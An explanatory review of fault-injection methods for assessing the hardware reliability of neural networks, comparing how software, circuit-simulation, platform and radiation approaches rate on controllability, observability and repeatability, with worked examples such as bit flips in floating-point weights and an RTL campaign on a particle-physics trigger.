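# Controllability, observability and repeatability as criteria for comparing fault-injection methods for neural networks

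## Hardware faults in neural networks and the ways of injecting them

Fault injection means deliberately causing a hardware fault, or imitating its effect, to find out how a computer system behaves. When the system runs a neural network, the experimenter usually wants to know how often a fault changes the network's output and which parts of the hardware or the network most need protection. Neural networks now classify images aboard satellites and detect objects for cars, and radiation, wear and manufacturing defects can cause faults in the chips that run them, as in any other chips.

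An experimenter can inject faults in a simulation, on a working chip or with a particle beam. Researchers often compare these methods by three criteria. Controllability is the ability to choose where and when a fault occurs. Observability is the ability to see events and states inside the system, not only its final output. Repeatability is the ability to run the same injection experiment again.

Hardware engineers use the word "fault" in a narrow sense. They start from a network that works as its designers intended and study what happens when the hardware running it malfunctions. They leave aside flawed algorithms and poor training data, which Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) count among the faults of an AI system in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*.

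### What the hardware does during an inference

Inference means running a trained network on a new input, and it consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions. Each neuron receives numbers from the layer before it, the activations, and multiplies each by a weight, a number that training has settled. It adds up the products and a constant, the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Ahmadilivani (2025), in *Assessment and Enhancement of Hardware Reliability for Deep Neural Networks*, writes this as

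N_i = φ(Σ_j X_j W_ij + b)

where X_j is the jth incoming activation, W_ij the weight that neuron i applies to it, b the bias and φ the non-linear function. A popular φ is ReLU, which turns every negative sum into zero and leaves the others alone.

Memory holds the weights and activations, and processing elements do the arithmetic. Each element multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Many accelerators (chips built for neural networks) arrange these elements in a grid called a systolic array. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) describes an array in which each cell holds one 8-bit weight. Activations enter from the left and move right through the cells. Each cell multiplies the incoming activation by its weight, adds the product to a partial sum from above and passes the new sum down. A 32-bit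 accumulator at the bottom of each column collects the total. A rounding stage then reduces the total to 8 bits, a lookup table applies the non-linear function, and a pooling unit may keep only the largest of several neighbouring results.

Registers all along this path hold the numbers between steps. A register is a row of flip-flops that each store one bit, and any of them can hold the wrong value.

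### From fault to error to wrong output

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the terms that most of the field uses. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. For example, if a neutron strikes a memory cell and flips one bit of a weight, the bit flip is the fault. The incorrect value of the weight and of every sum that includes it are errors. If the network then labels a picture of a forest as water, the system has failed.

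A fault often does not cause a wrong result, as Avižienis and colleagues point out for computers in general. Engineers call such a fault masked. The program may never read the damaged cell, or may overwrite it first. ReLU outputs zero whether a sum is the correct −3 or a faulty −40. In the accelerator above, rounding discards the lowest bits of each 32-bit total, along with any error confined to those bits. Even an error that reaches the last layer may change the scores only slightly and leave the same class on top.

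An unmasked fault can be detected if the program crashes or hangs, or if an error-correcting code (extra bits stored alongside the data) finds an error in memory that it cannot correct. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's count from a 54-day training run of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), in which uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the job 72 times, about once every 18 hours. These interruptions were expensive, but the operators knew about the errors. Silent data corruption, a wrong output without any crash or warning, is worse. It can do lasting damage in training because small deviations can compound through billions of updates, as *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes.

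Faults also differ in how long they last. A permanent fault is irreversible physical damage, such as a worn-out transistor. A transient fault comes from a passing disturbance and leaves the device intact. Ahmadilivani gives the flux of neutrons able to cause transient faults as about 14 per square centimetre per hour on the ground, and 228 times as much at an altitude of 10 kilometres. A neutron strike can cause a fault only if it deposits more than a critical charge in the circuit. Intermittent faults fall between permanent and transient ones. They come and go, for example when a transistor is only partly worn. Waiting for faults to occur naturally is slow, and their occurrence depends on conditions. Meta (2025) lists temperature, clock frequency, workload and manufacturing parameters among the factors behind hard-to-catch errors in its own machines.

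Experimenters rarely model the physics of hardware faults and instead use two abstractions, the bit flip and the stuck-at fault, which Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues (2022) define in *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies*. A bit flip turns a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse, and lasts until something writes a new value to the location. It usually represents a transient fault. A stuck-at fault holds a bit or wire at 0 or at 1 whatever the system writes there, and usually represents a permanent fault. A stuck-at-1 fault has no effect while the correct value is 1, so permanent damage can still produce errors that appear only occasionally. The survey lists signal delays, broken lines and bridges between neighbouring wires as mechanisms in modern chips that neither model describes.

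### One flipped bit in one weight

How much harm a bit flip does depends heavily on which bit it hits. Take a weight of 0.5 in the common 32-bit floating-point format. The format has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number E, and 23 fraction bits (the mantissa) that encode the digits after the point in 1.m. For ordinary numbers the value is

(−1)^s × 2^(E−127) × 1.m

The number 0.5 is 2^−1, so its sign bit is 0, its exponent field holds 126 (01111110 in binary) and its fraction bits are all 0. Flipping a single bit gives the following results.

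| Bit flipped | Exponent field afterwards | New value of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| none | 01111110 | 0.5 |
| sign | 01111110 | −0.5 |
| lowest fraction bit | 01111110 | about 0.50000006 |
| lowest exponent bit | 01111111 | 1.0 |
| second-highest exponent bit | 00111110 | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| highest exponent bit | 11111110 | 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38 |

Flipping the lowest fraction bit of a 32-bit float has no noticeable effect on a network. Flipping the top exponent bit can put a 39-digit number into a sum whose other terms may be around one, and that sum then dominates all the computations that follow. Ko and colleagues work through the same case for bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the same exponent field as the 32-bit float, and derive general bounds. A flip in the fraction changes a value by at most half its size, and a sign flip changes it by exactly twice its size. A flip in exponent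 bit p, counting from zero at the low end, multiplies or divides the value by 2^(2^p), which for the top bit is 2^128.

The effect of a bit flip depends on the stored value as well as the bit's position. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 1.0 into infinity but 2.0 into zero. For a weight, the experimenter can calculate the damaged value once and test it on every input. An activation changes with the input, so an activation fault is fully specified only when the input is specified too. *TreeFI* (2026), a method for sampling faults according to the values they hit, makes this explicit. The effect also depends on the number format. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, and one flip can change it by at most 128 steps on a scale of 256.

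### A campaign from golden run to result

A single injection provides very little information, so experimenters plan a series of injections, called a campaign, and analyse the results together. For example, Jonckers and colleagues ran a campaign with three small networks on a simulated description of the systolic-array accelerator. The networks were a three-layer network and LeNet, a small image classifier, both trained on handwritten digits, and a version of LeNet trained on small colour photographs.

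One simulation-based method first loads the network's weights and biases into the simulated memories, then runs a fault-free inference on one image. The output of this golden run is the reference for that image. The simulator then runs the same image again and forces a fault in a random flip-flop of a register at a random clock cycle. Comparing the two outputs shows whether the fault left the output unchanged, changed the scores but not the predicted class, or changed the class. After many repetitions over several images, the counts of these outcomes give, for each kind of register, the probability that a fault changes only the scores and the probability that it changes the class.

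In the three-layer network, a fault in the 32-bit accumulator changed the class about 25% of the time, while faults in the array's 8-bit registers had little effect. Jonckers and colleagues attribute this to the accumulator's ability to represent much larger numbers and to the long time it holds its total while products keep arriving. With LeNet, the highest rate fell to about 2.5% on the same digits but rose to 30% on photographs. They think the rise more likely reflects the network's lower accuracy on photographs (70.8%, against 98.6% on digits) than the change of dataset. They may be right, but accuracy and dataset changed together, so the campaign cannot separate their effects.

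Each faulty run is compared with the golden run, not with the true label. If the network misclassifies an image without any fault, a faulty run that makes the same mistake counts as unharmed. Campaigns also differ in how they classify outcomes. Ahmadilivani's review includes studies that count a corruption only when the top class changes, studies that count it when the correct class drops out of the top five, and others that set a threshold on the change in the network's confidence. Experiments on physical devices also have to record crashes and hangs. Corruption rates are comparable only between experiments that define corruption the same way.

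### Four ways to produce a fault

Ruospo and colleagues divide the methods into four. Their division also yields the best-known ratings of the methods on the three criteria.

Software-level simulation changes a number in a model of the network without hardware details, typically by flipping a bit in a weight or an activation. It needs little more than a machine-learning framework such as PyTorch, and it is the most common approach among the 139 papers in Ahmadilivani's review. Ko and colleagues used it to compare an image classifier, ResNet-50, with two language models, flipping random bits in weights and activations and repeating each setting 100 times. At one flipped bit per billion, ResNet-50 kept its accuracy, while Llama-3.1-8B did no better than guessing. They conclude that language models can be much more fragile. However, the same rate produces more faults in a larger model. Llama's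 eight billion weights of 16 bits make 128 billion bits, so that rate flips well over a hundred of them, while ResNet-50, with some 25 million weights, gets fewer than one flip in its weights on average.

In hardware-level simulation, the simulator runs the network on a simulated circuit and overrides the value of a chosen register or wire during the run. The circuit is usually described at register-transfer level (RTL), as registers and the logic that computes their next contents at each clock tick. The campaign by Jonckers and colleagues is of this kind. Simulation can also go down to individual logic gates, but this takes more computing time. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a gate-level campaign on a production-class GPU that took more than three million simulator hours. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip patterns it found in corrupted results, which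 is a problem for the many software-level studies that flip one bit at a time.

In platform-based injection, the network runs on a physical chip, and software writes a wrong value into the chip's memory or registers or reconfigures the chip so that it misbehaves. *SPINE* (Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues, 2026) does this on a small embedded Arm processor. A debugger flips one random bit in a layer's stored weights, and the board then classifies the whole dataset. If every output matches the fault-free output, the flip stays and the debugger adds another. At the first misprediction, the researchers log the combination of flips, reload clean weights and start again, until the layer has produced 100 misclassifications. This procedure imitates how bit flips accumulate in a satellite's memory between reloads. On a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose configuration bits determine its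 circuitry, the experimenter can instead flip a configuration bit, which changes the circuit that processes the numbers in memory but not the numbers themselves.

In radiation-based injection, the experimenter places the running device in a particle beam or near a radioactive source, and the particles deposit charge in the silicon and upset whatever they happen to hit. Most of these tests on neural networks use neutrons with an energy spectrum like that of atmospheric neutrons. Some expose the entire chip, as in one study that irradiated a whole GPU throughout the experiment. Others have a narrower target. In a test that Ruospo and colleagues describe, the beam fell on the memory chip that held the weights and caused a mixture of single bit flips, stuck-at faults and errors covering whole blocks.

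The borders between the four are not firm. *Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches for the Reliability Assessment* (Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues, 2021) lists Ares, a tool that flips bits in weights and activations, among the platform-based methods, while Ahmadilivani's thesis lists it among the hardware-independent software tools. Both placements are understandable because the network runs on a real GPU, and the classification depends on whether that GPU is the object under test or only the computer running the simulation. Many authors also use the term "emulation" for what Ruospo and colleagues call platform-based injection.

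The word "fault" is also used loosely. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023), a literature review, separates the fault model, which describes the physical cause, from the error model, which describes its effect at the level where the experimenter works. The link between the two is fairly direct in a circuit simulation, but they tend to merge in a software-level simulation that includes no hardware, where a flipped bit in a weight represents both the cause and the effect.

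### One processing element, many neurons

A neural network has far more neurons than an ordinary accelerator has processing elements, so each element computes many neurons in turn. Ruospo and colleagues conclude from this that one faulty element corresponds to many faulty neurons. Much software-level work nevertheless treats each neuron as a part that can break independently of the others.

In an array with 16 columns, each column computes eight neurons of a 128-neuron layer, one after another. A stuck-at fault in one column's accumulator can corrupt all eight, as well as neurons in every other layer that uses the column. A brief bit flip in that accumulator would corrupt only one sum. A bit flip in a weight register falls between these cases, because it affects every product its cell computes until the next weight is loaded. Damaging one randomly chosen neuron in a software model reproduces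 at most the brief bit flip in the accumulator.

Two experiments give direct evidence that the same network tolerates faults differently on different hardware. When Jonckers and colleagues enlarged the array without changing the three-layer network, the 32-bit registers became less sensitive to faults. Guimarães and colleagues changed only how the same 4-bit weights were stored, either one to a byte, with half of each byte unused, or two to a byte. The packed version tolerated fewer bit flips before its first misprediction because almost every flip now hit a bit that was in use.

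Chips also contain much hardware that does not correspond to any neuron. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), a study that disturbed a commercial accelerator with electromagnetic pulses, gives the example of the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. A flipped bit there can make the processor execute the wrong code, an error that changing weights or activations in a software model cannot reproduce.

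## How the three criteria arose and how the methods are rated

The three criteria come from testing fault-tolerant computers, which have built-in mechanisms that detect hardware faults and let the system continue or at least stop safely. Engineers injected faults into these computers to check whether the mechanisms worked. By the 1990s they had several injection methods and needed criteria for choosing among them.

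Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer (1997), in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, divided the hardware techniques by whether the injector touches the chip. In contact techniques, probes or a special socket change the voltages or currents at the chip's pins, and the experimenter has good control over the time and location of each fault. Contactless techniques expose the chip to heavy ions or an electromagnetic field. Engineers like them because they imitate natural disturbances, but the exact time and place of a fault are difficult to set because nobody can control exactly when a radioactive source emits an ion.

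Software injection was the newer alternative. A program corrupts memory, registers or the code of another program, which requires no expensive equipment. This method can reach only the parts of the chip that software can access, and the injecting code may disturb the program under test.

Hsueh and colleagues choose a method first by the type of fault and then by the criteria. They recommend a hardware injector for stuck-at faults because it gives control over the location and because software can imitate permanent faults only with a large slowdown, if at all. Hardware and software can both flip a bit in a memory cell, so the choice there may depend on cost, accuracy, disturbance of the system and repeatability. They treat observation mainly as a matter of monitoring equipment. Extra hardware can capture effects too brief for software to record, but it costs more and limits the number of observation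 points.

Controllability and observability have other meanings in related fields. In control theory, a system is controllable if suitable inputs can steer it from any state to any other in finite time, and observable if one can work out its internal state from its outputs. In circuit testing, controllability is the ease of setting an internal wire to 0 or 1 from the circuit's inputs, and observability is the ease of reading that wire's value at the outputs.

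### Four techniques on one computer

Most laboratories used their own technique on their own machine, so differences in their results could come from either. Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues (*Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques*, 2003) applied four techniques to the same machine, a fault-tolerant distributed computer called MARS from the Vienna University of Technology. Each MARS node had to be "fail-silent", meaning it could send only correct messages, no messages, or messages that every receiver could recognise as wrong.

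The test set-up had five nodes. One received the faults, another ran the same program without faults, and a third compared their messages. The remaining nodes supplied input data and loaded the software. The program came from a demonstration in which a computer keeps a ball rolling in a circle on a tilting plate. Simulated data replaced the camera.

Researchers in Gothenburg placed a processor from the node in a miniature vacuum chamber with a californium-252 source, whose heavy ions flipped bits at random places in the chip. Those in Toulouse forced up to three pins of a chip at a time to 0 or 1. Those in Vienna subjected the node to bursts of electromagnetic interference, either between two metal plates around the whole board or through a probe on top of one chip. The software technique, begun in Vienna and continued in Berlin, flipped one random bit in the program's instructions or data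 before the program was loaded.

The researchers could not observe the errors inside the chips, so they recorded which of the node's own checks caught each error. This gave them indirect evidence of the errors that each technique produced. Hardware checks in the processor and the circuits around it caught events such as illegal instructions and memory parity errors. The operating system and the compiled program contained further checks. At the top level, the end-to-end checks were checksums on messages and double execution of each task.

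Which checks caught the errors depended heavily on the injection technique. The processor's built-in checks caught most of the errors caused by heavy ions, while pin forcing mainly triggered checks outside the processor. When interference came through the probe alone, almost every detected error was a spurious interrupt, a signal whose source the processor cannot find. When enabled, the end-to-end checks caught over 95% of the errors from bits flipped in the program's data, but at most 3.6% of the errors from any physical technique. Bits flipped in the instructions behaved more like physical faults, and hardware checks caught over 60% of the resulting errors, but none of the software injections in the comparison triggered the special checking circuits outside the processor.

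With the end-to-end checks off, hardware checks caught more than 70% of the errors under every technique. An experimenter who tested only that configuration and looked only at the totals could have concluded that the four techniques were nearly equivalent.

Arlat and colleagues concluded that the techniques are "rather complementary", since they largely produce different types of errors. Under a rule they had set out beforehand, an experimenter needs both techniques if their errors differ, but can drop the one that costs more or is harder to control if the errors are nearly the same. Good controllability is therefore a reason to prefer one technique only when both produce similar errors. They noted that software injection had become the preferred approach because of its controllability, repeatability and low cost, but warned that the version they used could be ill suited to testing checks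 built into the hardware.

The experiment varied technique and location together, so the results cannot show how much each contributed. The ions struck processors, the forced pins belonged mostly to buffer chips next to the processors, and the software flips affected only the application program. This limitation matters little to someone choosing a technique, because the choice also determines which locations they can reach.

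### Grades on eight properties

Arlat and colleagues also graded the techniques on eight properties, counting control over place and time separately. The table summarizes the assessments in their text. "Efficacy" means that few injections target parts of the system that the program never uses.

| Property | Heavy ions | Pin forcing | Electromagnetic interference | Software injection before the run |
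|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | high | medium | similar to pin forcing | low to medium |
| Controllability | low for place, none for time | high on MARS | low for place, limited for time | medium to high |
| Repeatability | very low or none | good for the fault, less certain for the resulting error | very low or none | very high |
| Reproducibility | good | no difficulty reported | hard to obtain | no difficulty reported |
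| Non-intrusiveness | low | medium | high | high |
| Time measurement | needs a second, synchronised chip | easy | difficult | possible but tedious |
| Efficacy | high | high | high | low |

No technique is best on every property. Heavy ions reach places inside a chip that the other techniques cannot, but the experimenter has almost no control over where or when they cause faults. Software injection is easy to direct and repeat, but up to 42% of the bit flips in the program's data had no visible effect. Electromagnetic interference requires no connection to the chip, but slight changes in voltage produced significantly different results.

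Some of these grades depend on the machine. Pin forcing scored high on controllability because MARS ran at moderate clock speeds and contained many simple chips with accessible pins. Arlat and colleagues expected dense integration and fast clocks to be major obstacles to pin forcing in modern systems. Wikipedia's *Fault injection*, a draft chapter posted by the European research project AMBER, goes further, calling the pin-level technique obsolete as a general method for computer systems.

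A method's grade can also depend on how a criterion is defined. In *Integration and Comparison of Three Physical Fault Injection Techniques*, an earlier comparison of the three physical techniques on MARS, Karlsson, Folkesson and colleagues graded a single property that covered both exact repetition of an injection and statistical agreement between results. They rated heavy ions "medium". The 2003 comparison graded the two abilities separately, and heavy ions did very badly on repetition but well on agreement, so the earlier "medium" had described neither well.

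The eight properties do not include observability, although the MARS researchers lacked it in their own experiments. In the heavy-ion runs with double execution, 0.5% of the errors still violated fail-silence, which was unexpected because a transient fault should not corrupt both executions in the same way. The researchers suspected a latch-up, a parasitic short circuit that an ion can trigger and that can last long enough to corrupt both executions. They added a third execution with fixed inputs and known results. It caught 0.8% of the errors, and the violations disappeared. This supported their suspicion, but they admitted that the set-up did not provide enough observability to prove it without a logic analyser to follow what the processor was doing.

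Observability soon became a criterion too. In *A Survey on Fault Injection Techniques*, Ziade, Ayoubi and Velazco (2004) judged hardware, software and simulation techniques on both controllability and observability. The Wikipedia draft lists controllability, observability and repeatability, along with reproducibility, reachability and three kinds of representativeness.

### The ratings for neural networks

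In *Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches*, the first of two comparisons by the same six researchers, Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues (2021) compared the four methods for neural networks by cost, precision and the time one injection takes. They remarked that software-level simulation offers great controllability, but they did not grade the methods on controllability, observability or repeatability.

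Their later survey, the source of the fourfold division of methods, added controllability, observability and repeatability, as well as development effort and early availability in the design process. It also renamed precision "exactness". These are its grades for the three criteria and for exactness, cost and injection time:

| | Software-level simulation | Hardware-level simulation | Platform-based injection | Radiation-based injection |
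|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Observability | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Repeatability | High | High | High | Medium-Low |
| Exactness | Low | Medium-High | Low-Medium | Very High |
| Cost | Low | Low | Medium-High | High |
| Injection time | Low | High | Medium-Low | Low |

Ruospo and colleagues give a short reason for most of the grades. In a simulation, developers can build the injection tool to place a fault wherever and whenever they want. Doing so on a physical platform may also be straightforward, but a network written in PyTorch passes through several layers of translation before the chip executes it. The experimenter can lose some control and visibility in those layers. In a beam experiment, the experimenter cannot control the source of the faults.

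The survey rates observability as high in software-level simulation because the experimenter can follow the model's internal events. In a simulated circuit, observing every internal state becomes harder as the circuit grows more complex. On physical devices, experimenters usually watch only the output signals. According to a note to the survey's table, the three lower observability grades all depend on hardware complexity.

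All of these grades are the judgements of six specialists, who call their comparison qualitative. The MARS researchers had run their four techniques on one computer and measured the differences, but the specialists did not run the four methods on one network. They also say that injection times were difficult to compare, because these depend on the instruments, the radiation source and how many experiments run in parallel. Their judgement also shifted slightly. In 2021 they rated the precision of software-level simulation as low-medium, the same as platform-based injection, and in the later survey they rated its exactness as low.

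The cost row is the least convincing. Ruospo and colleagues define cost as everything the assessment requires, including time and resources, but rate the cost of hardware-level simulation as low because it needs no special device. They also describe it as very expensive in simulation time, with a single inference of a seven-layer network taking about 25 minutes. A campaign repeats the inference many times, so the low rating is right only if computing time is nearly free.

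The "Medium-Low" repeatability grade for radiation is also odd, because the survey's own description sounds worse. The survey defines repeatability as the number of times the process can be repeated with the same injection framework, and describes this as unrealisable for radiation because most devices cannot be used again afterwards. Arlat and colleagues had marked heavy ions down for a different reason, the lack of control over individual faults, which would remain even if every chip survived.

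In the platform-based column, one grade covers both bit flips in a network's weights and changes in an FPGA's configuration memory. Ruospo and colleagues themselves say that corrupting the configuration memory gives higher exactness than injecting errors into a high-level model of the network, so a researcher planning an FPGA campaign should not rely on the column's "Low-Medium" grade.

### Other grades for the same methods

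Surveys agree most on which methods offer the most and the least controllability. Ziade and colleagues give simulation the maximum controllability, and Kooli and Di Natale (2014), in *A Survey on Simulation-Based Fault Injection Tools for Complex Systems*, also rate it above hardware injection. The surveys that assess radiation separately all report that the experimenter has little control over the individual fault.

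The grades for software injection on a physical machine vary more. On MARS, it was among the most controllable techniques, with a grade of medium to high. Ruospo and colleagues give a grade of medium to platform-based injection, a category that includes it. Ziade and colleagues call the controllability of software injection limited, because software can corrupt only the registers and memory locations visible to a programmer and not, for example, the processor's pipeline.

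These assessments contradict each other less than they appear to. Arlat and colleagues warned that grades depend heavily on which techniques are compared, and their set included no simulation. A program that flips a chosen bit looks very controllable compared with a californium source, but restricted compared with a simulator that can override any wire at any clock cycle. Ziade and colleagues also count restricted access against controllability, whereas the MARS comparison graded reachability separately. A survey that reuses a grade from another therefore needs to include the original list of methods and the definition of the criterion for the grade to be meaningful.

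Surveys disagree on the observability of hardware-level simulation. Ruospo and colleagues rate it medium, but Ziade and colleagues say simulation offers maximum observability if the model is detailed enough. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) cites a survey by Rech in which RTL injection has full observability but requires longer simulations. Jonckers and colleagues chose an RTL simulation for their accelerator study partly because it would show fault propagation much better than a beam test.

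The higher rating better describes what an RTL simulator can do, since the simulator computes the value of every register and can record any of them. "Medium" describes the practical difficulty of following so many signals in a complex design. The rating is also hard to compare with the "High" for software-level simulation, which refers to a good view of the network's numbers rather than a partial view of a much larger system. A software model is easy to inspect because it leaves the hardware out, and it misses certain failures in the flow of execution, a point that *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* also takes from Rech.

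The sharpest disagreement is about realism. Ruospo and colleagues give radiation the highest grade for exactness and platform-based injection one of the lowest. The Wikipedia draft states that faults in simulation and FPGA emulation often represent real faults better than artificial faults injected into a real system. This claim depends on considering separately how well the faults, the workload and the target system represent reality. A physical machine usually represents the target system better because it contains the actual hardware, but a simulated circuit can have more realistic faults because the experimenter can place them in internal logic that software on a real chip cannot reach.

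"Exactness" combines two qualities in one grade: how realistic the fault is and how closely the tested system matches the actual device. Radiation does well on both because real particles strike a real chip. For the other methods, a single grade does not distinguish a realistic fault in an approximate model from an artificial fault in the actual device.

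## Controllability: choosing where and when a fault occurs

A fault-injection method can give control over where a fault occurs but not when. An experimenter who corrupts a program before loading it can choose exactly which bit to change, but that bit is then wrong from the start of the run.

The usual definition of controllability leaves out the kind of fault. At the same place and moment, an experimenter may want a single bit flip, two neighbouring flips or a bit stuck at 1, and injection tools vary widely in the kinds they offer. One can therefore describe a fault as a triple (p, t, k) of place, time and kind. Control is complete if the experimenter can specify one triple and get exactly that fault. The more triples a single command may produce, the weaker the control.

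Controllability is distinct from reachability, which is the set of places p in which a method can cause a fault at all. On MARS, heavy ions had the widest reach but almost no control, while the software technique could pick an exact bit but could not target processor registers and had little access to peripheral chips. A comparison based only on controllability will therefore favour methods with a small, orderly set of targets.

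### One intended fault in a software model

The methods are easiest to compare on a single intended fault. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and produces one grid of numbers, called a channel, for each filter. Suppose the experimenter wants to flip a specific bit of the number at row 10, column 12 of channel 5, only while the network classifies a specific image.

A software-level tool can do this with a few lines of configuration. In *enpheeph* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2022), a tool for PyTorch, the user gives the layer's name, the target (its weights or its output), the fault type and the indices of the affected elements. Here the indices are 5, 10 and 12, plus one for the image if the network processes several at once. The tool builds a mask, a pattern that marks the bits to change, and attaches a hook, a function that PyTorch runs whenever it executes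 that layer. The hook applies the mask to the layer's output, and the next layer receives the damaged number. Removing the hook restores the original model.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MRFI*, divide the same job into three steps. A "quantizer" first converts the numbers into the format that the hardware would use, a "selector" then returns the positions to damage, and an "error model" determines what happens to the numbers there. Spyrou, Hamdioui and Stratigopoulos (2024), in *SpikeFI*, write the operation for a bit flip in a weight w as

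ŵ = Q^−1(Q(w) ⊕ 2^b)

where Q converts the weight into a binary number of fixed length, ⊕ 2^b flips bit b, and Q^−1 converts the result back.

MRFI keeps these settings in a text file, separate from the network's code. A short version of the file applies one kind of fault to several layers. The full version has the same nested structure as the network, with separate settings for every module, which a script can change between runs. The selector can return fixed positions, to imitate a permanent defect, or random positions at a chosen error rate.

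When fault positions are chosen at random, the expected number of faults per run can be less than one. For example, a layer with 100,000 values and an error rate of one in a million has an expected 0.1 faults. Rounding this down to zero would mean that no run ever contained a fault, so Huang and colleagues draw the number from a Poisson distribution with mean 0.1. About one run in ten then contains a fault.

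Precise control over where a fault occurs can change what a designer learns. Huang and colleagues found that, in three layers of the image classifier VGG-11, sensitivity to faults varied more between the channels of one layer than between layers. A designer whose tool can select only whole layers would miss this variation and might protect an entire layer when only a few channels needed protection.

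Not every software tool offers such control. According to the comparison by Colucci and colleagues, TensorFI2, InjectTF2 and TorchFI all choose the element within a layer at random, so a user would get the intended fault only by chance. The "High" grade for software-level simulation describes what a developer can build, and a particular tool may offer much less control.

Experimenters can control where a fault occurs more precisely than when. A PyTorch model has no clock, so they can choose the image and the layer but not a moment within the layer's computation. SpikeFI is a partial exception because it simulates spiking networks, whose neurons communicate by brief pulses at discrete time steps. A transient fault can last for a chosen number of these steps. SpikeFI also offers an unusually wide range of fault types, including neurons that never fire, neurons that fire continuously and neurons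 with a shifted firing threshold.

These tools are limited mainly in where they can inject faults. Colucci and colleagues write that, without knowledge of the underlying platform, software-level injection can directly address only the values and indices of tensors, the arrays that hold a layer's weights and outputs. Faults injected there represent faults in the memory that stores the weights and outputs. The partial sums inside a processing element and the signals that control it have no tensor index.

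### A signal and a clock cycle

To inject a fault into a simulated circuit, the experimenter has to specify a signal name and a clock cycle. Targeting a particular value in the network therefore requires first finding out where and when the circuit computes it. On a systolic array, software rewrites a convolution as a multiplication of two matrices and cuts the matrices into tiles that fit the array. In one common arrangement, each processing element accumulates one value of the result, so the value at channel 5, row 10, column 12 belongs to one processing element during one series of clock cycles.

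This reveals an ambiguity in the intended fault that was not visible in software. The sum in the accumulator is complete only at the end of the series. Flipping bit b of an integer sum adds 2^b if the bit is 0 and subtracts 2^b if it is 1, so a flip halfway through can increase the result where a flip at the end would decrease it. "A given bit of a given value" fully describes the fault for a PyTorch tool, but a circuit simulator also requires the register that holds the value and the cycle at which the flip occurs.

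*ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) connects the two levels. PyTorch runs the network, but one tile of one multiplication runs in a circuit simulation of a systolic array from Gemmini, an open-source accelerator. Verilator translates the circuit description into C++ code that updates the registers of a chain one after another, starting from the far end. To corrupt a register, ENFOR-SA flips a bit in the register that feeds it, just before the clock advances. Because the registers update in this order, the target copies the wrong value before the feeding register receives its own correct value from its predecessor. This leaves an error only in the target and requires no change to the circuit description. Tonetto and colleagues injected the same faults with HDFIT, a tool that adds injection code to every assignment in the circuit, and obtained identical faulty results.

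The simulation can also inject faults in new places, including the two control signals of each element in the Gemmini array. The "valid" signal indicates that new data have arrived. If a fault sets it to 0, the element skips one multiplication. The "propagate" signal makes an element take over the accumulator value of the element above, and it should stay at 0 during the computation. A fault that sets it to 1 overwrites the element's sum and, because the signal travels down the column, the sums of all the elements below. These faults therefore do the most damage near the top of a column.

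No tensor index corresponds to either signal. A software tool could imitate the resulting errors, for example by replacing part of a column of results, but its user would first have to learn from the circuit what those errors look like. ENFOR-SA simulates only the array in circuit detail, so it cannot inject faults into the accelerator's on-chip memories or the unit that moves data in and out.

### Failures outside the network's numbers

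A fault in a "valid" signal still produces a wrong number, but other faults stop the flow of data. Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger for Belle II*, studied faults of this second kind in a system built for actual use. Belle II is a particle-physics experiment in Japan. Its detector produces far more data than can be stored, so an electronic system called a trigger selects in real time what to keep. Part of the trigger uses a graph neural network, which processes data points together with the relations between them. The network runs on an FPGA and groups the detector's energy measurements into clusters. Data take 1,846 nanoseconds to pass through the network.

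Only 55% of the design's 211,245 signals belong to the block that computes the network. The rest belong to blocks that prepare the input, select clusters from the network's output and package the results for transmission. The researchers looked for three kinds of failure. In a deadlock, some part of the design stops making progress. In a timeout, the simulation fails to finish in the expected time. In a packet-integrity violation, the output stream's structure is too damaged for the receiving equipment to read. Software-level injection cannot produce any of these failures, because each layer in a PyTorch model hands a complete tensor to the next, without circuit handshakes or packets that a fault could disrupt.

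Each injected fault flipped one bit of one signal. Testing each signal in a separate run would have taken about 488 days, even with parallel simulations, so the researchers injected many faults per run. When they targeted the full design, they injected faults at random intervals averaging 1,846 nanoseconds. They injected 1,442,840 faults in total.

They also used their control over place to ask two different questions. In the first campaign, they injected faults into one part of the design at a time, at a rate proportional to its number of signals:

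λ_part = λ_full × N_part / N_full

where λ is the rate of faults and N the number of signals. This imitates uniform radiation, in which a large part receives more hits than a small one. In the second campaign, every part received faults at the full rate, which shows how sensitive each part is to a given number of faults. The table gives the mean time to failure in microseconds of simulated time.

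| Part of the design | Signals | Rate proportional to size | Same rate for every part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input preparation | 47,902 | 78.3 | 30.3 |
| Neural network | 116,158 | 79.7 | 46.8 |
| Cluster selection | 6,010 | 486.4 | 59.5 |
| Transmission | 40,982 | 236.4 | 108.8 |
| Full design | 211,245 | 44.1 | 44.1 |

Cluster selection is small and faults rarely hit it in the first campaign, which is mostly why it seems by far the most robust part there. At equal rates, it fails sooner than the transmission block. Input preparation is the most sensitive part at equal rates. In the first campaign, it fails about as soon as the network block, although it has fewer than half as many signals. A study confined to the network's weights and activations would have left out input preparation.

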